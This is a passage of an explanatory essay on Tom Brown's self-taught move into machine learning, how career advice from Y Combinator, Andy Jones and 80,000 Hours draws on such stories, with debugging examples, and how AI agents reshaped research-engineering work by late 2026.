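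His other tip was to check the shapes of tensors, the tables of numbers that pass through a network. Suppose a model makes three correct predictions: 1, 2 and 3. If the program stores the predictions as a column and the correct answers as a row, the software may silently expand both into three-by-three tables and subtract every answer from every prediction, instead of subtracting each answer from its own prediction. The average squared error then comes out as 1.33 instead of 0, so training will change a model that was already right. Brown advised adding a line of code that stops the program whenever a table has the wrong shape, rather than writing the expected shape in a comment, which the program would ignore.

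### Running Anthropic's computing

The core of the group that left to found Anthropic came from OpenAI's safety and scaling teams, which both reported to Dario and Daniela Amodei. Brown says these colleagues took the scaling laws the most seriously. He spent most of Anthropic's first year building the software to train a model and finding the computers to train it on. The company had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, but was unsure whether to release it. Brown admits that it made a mistake by waiting too long to build the systems for serving Claude to customers.

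His title is now Chief Compute Officer. On Lightcone, he said that Anthropic runs its models on GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Using all three gives the company access to more chips than any one kind would, and lets it run each job on the chip that does it best. But his performance engineers have to split their time across three platforms, and it is harder to write good software for all of them. He considers reliable low-level software the most important part of the work, for the same reason he preferred PyTorch in 2019.

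Much of Brown's job now concerns problems that programming can't solve. In August 2025, he estimated that the industry's spending on computing for advanced AI was roughly tripling every year, and he expected electricity to be the main bottleneck, especially in the United States. He wanted the country to permit more data centres and make it easier to build nuclear power stations.

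## How the story is used as career advice, and how far it applies now

### Y Combinator's version

Y Combinator makes the most direct use of Brown's story. The Lightcone episode's description calls him "a self-taught engineer" who went from a B-minus in linear algebra to playing a key part in the scaling breakthroughs. A host asked about his six months of study on behalf of software engineers in their twenties who want to become AI researchers. An advertisement midway through the interview invites listeners to apply to Y Combinator's next batch. The firm funds people who leave safe careers, so it has an interest in stories where leaving worked out.

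Brown taught himself ML, but he had already learned engineering through an MIT education and about five years at startups. A listener who takes "self-taught engineer" literally will think he began with much less.

At the end of the interview, the hosts asked Brown what he would tell his younger self, and mentioned students who wonder whether to stay in college. He recommended taking more risks and working on things that would impress one's friends or make an idealised version of oneself proud. A host then added that degrees and jobs at famous technology companies are irrelevant, and Brown said "Yeah, exactly." The summary that InfoCaptor prints above the transcript attributes the point about credentials to Brown. He did agree with it, but he had gone back to MIT after his first startup, and earlier in the interview he said he might have learned more engineering at a large company.

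The first half of his advice would not have led him to AI, because his friends in 2014 thought the plan was weird and bad and would probably have been more impressed by another startup. The test of the idealised self fits his history better. Brown thinks his 2015 study plan is probably wrong for people now, but he did not offer the hosts a new one. His advice is about choosing a project, so an engineer who has already chosen AI needs something more specific.

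### Jones's argument for engineers

Other career advice draws on Brown's example without telling his story. Andy Jones (2021), an engineer at Anthropic, argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a shortage of engineers was holding back the company's safety work. Before GPT-3, he wrote, people who worried about advanced AI could only predict what might go wrong. After it, they could look for early forms of those problems in a real system and test fixes. These experiments needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom code, and few people in AI safety had learned to write software on that scale.

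Jones also argued that the line between engineers and researchers was disappearing, because even a first prototype now took serious engineering. He pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. He did not name them, but the first was Brown, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, where Jones was recruiting. He added that one of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the protocol the company's programs used to call each other. Jones worried that good engineers were applying for research positions, where employers judged them on their weaker skills.

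The GPT-3 paper's author list shows that an engineer can be central to an important result, but it doesn't show how an outsider gets into that position. Jones was writing for people who were nearly ready for such work. He asked readers whether they could add a feature to a major ML library such as PyTorch, or fix a serious bug in it, with a few weeks' work. He wrote that every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before moving into AI safety, and that experience with distributed systems and the ability to read ML papers were useful extras.

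Jones meant to write a second post for people who could not yet pass his test, but found the subject much harder than he expected. In a forum comment, he estimated that someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need a few months of full-time work to learn enough ML. He thought the path was longer and less predictable for everyone else. Brown's six months roughly fit this.

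The post was also a recruitment advertisement. Jones called it a "long-form pitch for the role" when he sent it to a mailing list for women in machine learning. Anthropic may well have been as short of engineers as he wrote, but a company gains from attracting many more applicants than it can hire.

### The 80,000 Hours guide and Daniel Ziegler

80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) is a more practical guide and does not use Brown as an example. According to the guide, some safety teams wanted software engineers with no ML experience, and anyone who could pass a Google programming interview might be ready to apply. Other jobs required experience building and debugging ML programs. For these, 80,000 Hours recommended learning the basics from a course and then doing at least 200 hours of focused practice.

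The practice was to choose a branch of ML that the target team worked on, read a few dozen of its main papers and rebuild a few well-known algorithms. 80,000 Hours told readers not to worry about inventing anything, and to email the team early for comments on their study plan. In February 2022 it added that the need for engineers seemed even greater, citing Jones. Jones had already referred readers who wanted to improve their skills to 80,000 Hours, so the two are not independent evidence of demand.

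The guide's example is Daniel Ziegler, who joined OpenAI's safety team in 2018. His route had a lot in common with Brown's:

| | Brown | Ziegler |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Startup engineer, new to ML | Strong software engineer with basic ML |
| Full-time study | Six months, about 1,000 hours | Six weeks, about 240 hours |
| Main subjects | Courses, textbooks, image classification | Reinforcement learning papers and algorithms |
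| Study partners | Members of South Park Commons | A housemate |
| Advice from | Greg Brockman and Pieter Abbeel | Dario Amodei, then head of OpenAI's safety team |
| First job at OpenAI | Game environments, with no ML for nine months | ML engineering for the safety team |

Ziegler and his housemate read 20 to 30 papers and spent about two hours on each, including discussion. That comes to 40 to 60 hours, so most of the six weeks went into programming. One family of algorithms they built was Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much future reward each possible move will bring. After every move, it corrects the estimate:

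new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount × best next estimate − old estimate)

The discount makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a program balances a pole on a cart and gets a reward of 1 for each moment the pole stays up. If the old estimate is 4, the best next estimate is 5, the discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (1 + 4.5 − 4) = 4.15.

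When the pole falls, there is no next moment, so the programmer has to use 0 in place of the best next estimate. If the programmer forgets, the program still runs but hardly learns that dropping the pole is bad. To catch errors like this, Ziegler and his housemate tried each algorithm on very easy tasks before harder ones such as Atari games. They also tracked how evenly the program spread its choices among the possible moves. They worked on one algorithm until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's published version. Ziegler later wished he had spent a little more time on the mathematics, which Brown had covered with two textbooks.

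Both men could already program well, studied full-time with someone else, and got advice from OpenAI before they had much work to show. Ziegler needed only a quarter of the time, perhaps because he knew from the start which team he wanted to join and what it worked on. Brown had to guess, since OpenAI did not exist when he made his plan. The two later worked together on the 2019 paper that applied learning from human preferences to language models, with Ziegler as first author and Brown as a co-author.

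### How typical Brown was

Brown and Ziegler both got in, so their cases cannot show how often such attempts succeed. People who study for six months and then return to web development are unlikely to be invited onto a podcast to talk about it. A few people who commented on Jones's post had been less successful. Anthropic had rejected one of them for a research position five minutes before they commented. Another, a self-taught web programmer, had spent four frustrating years looking for a way to work on ML or AI safety. This reader also mentioned that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had been surprised to receive 500 applications for its ML training camp.

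Like Brown, these readers are not a fair sample, since people with a complaint are more likely to comment. Brockman's estimate that about half of engineers succeed is better evidence, but it covers only the people he happened to see as an OpenAI co-founder. Brown's case is stronger evidence against his own early belief that only a superstar could help, because a single exception refutes it.

He also had advantages that many readers lack. The Twitch contract, rather than old savings, paid for his study, but only someone with skills that companies urgently want can earn enough in three months to take six months off. For people who could not pay for their own study, 80,000 Hours suggested applying for a grant. His education matters less than it may seem, since 80,000 Hours accepted comparable experience in place of a technical degree.

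His friendship with Brockman is harder to replace. A stranger can write to a team, as 80,000 Hours recommended, and Jones invited undecided readers to contact him. But an email from a stranger carries less weight than one from a friend, and new AI companies hire heavily from people they know. Brown told Lightcone that about 25 people from OpenAI joined Anthropic within a few months of its founding.

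Location was another barrier. In 2021 Anthropic required its staff to work in person, and a programmer in Ukraine was among the people who asked Jones about remote work. A parent who could work only part-time from home had decided not to apply.

Brown's timing was good too. Brockman told him that few people knew both ML and distributed systems, so half a year of study made him unusual. A beginner today can apply to far more jobs and teams than Brown could. Anthropic alone had about 2,000 employees by August 2025, according to Brown. But a beginner's skills are now much less unusual, because there are also far more qualified applicants. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* described a constant line of young AI PhDs around OpenAI's booth at a 2026 conference.

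### Whether the work makes AI safer

An engineer who gets a job at an AI company may still fail to make AI safer. The software that lets a safety team run experiments on a large model can also help the company train a stronger one. Brown's own work contributed to both safety and stronger models, since he helped develop a way to teach programs what people want and then led the engineering of GPT-3.

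Under Jones's post, a reader asked why anyone should expect this work to reduce risk, given the argument that OpenAI had increased it. Another replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the companies' safety research against what they add to the race between them. 80,000 Hours also warned that working at a leading AI company might cause harm.

Jones's argument is a good answer for engineers whose software is used to study models that would exist anyway, but a weaker one for engineers who make the next model possible. They have to assume that it is better for their company to build that model than to leave it to others. Brown himself told Lightcone that when his group left OpenAI, it was not at all clear to him that starting Anthropic was right for the world, though in hindsight he thinks it was.

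An engineer whose main aim is safety has reason to prefer Ziegler's route to Brown's, because Ziegler applied to a safety team and knew what he would be working on, while Brown took whatever work OpenAI had.

### What has changed by late 2026

In August 2025, Brown compared Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to a junior engineer. He said it could do some things that a very senior engineer would struggle with, but it needed a lot of guidance and was not good at choosing what to work on. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have since taken over a good deal of the work that a junior engineer might do on a research team.

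In its September 2026 report *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Several OpenAI teams had held regular sessions to help researchers with technical problems, but attendance fell during 2026 because agents had become good at solving them, and one team stopped its sessions. The Information reported that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks, and that human internships there were likely to be scarce.

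This affects the part of Tom Brown's route that looks easiest to copy. He offered to do anything useful, and OpenAI gave him a fairly well-defined programming job that did not require ML. Someone who makes the same offer now competes with AI agents for that kind of work.

Agents are much less reliable at other engineering tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported these estimates from a second OpenAI report in November:

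| Task | Period | Success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Work that takes a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Work that takes a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models or serves them to users | August to mid-October | 25% |

Code for serving models is close to Brown's speciality because it has to coordinate many machines to serve many users. The low figure suggests that his knowledge of distributed systems would still be valuable, perhaps more so than what he learned studying machine learning. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March does not measure the agents' abilities alone.

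People also still make most of the decisions about what to study. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents produced. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the study's sample of ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage.

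It is not clear how this affects the number of jobs. In a survey of 101 people for the same report, the typical respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to have the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and respondents might be less willing to give up real colleagues. According to EconoTimes, the amount of work going into safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September, which the company attributed partly to new hires. An engineer who wants to work on safety may therefore have a better chance than one who would take any research job.

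Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told a conference that Anthropic likes engineers who also understand design, product development or data science (Fortune, 2026). He also looks for people with little ego who can suggest an idea that may turn out to be bad, so Brown's offer to mop floors would presumably have appealed to him. But Cherny's examples come mostly from product work, so they are a loose guide to what a research team wants.

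Anyone who copies Brown's timetable also has to expect the job to change during the six months of study. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate, but even a much smaller rise would be a large change in six months.

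Learning to work as researchers now do can also be expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices. Over six months of working days, that would be about $300,000. A beginner can learn a lot with far less, and an agent can help find the kind of hidden bug that once took up weeks of Brockman's time. But the startup credits that paid for Brown's GPU would not cover practice in directing many agents at once on experiments of that size.

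Research engineers may now spend more of their time checking what agents produce. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from one of its models, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Rundown AI expects AI research to need more of this checking as agents suggest more improvements. Ziegler's exercise of rebuilding a known algorithm is good preparation, because beginners can practice finding mistakes when they already know the correct result.
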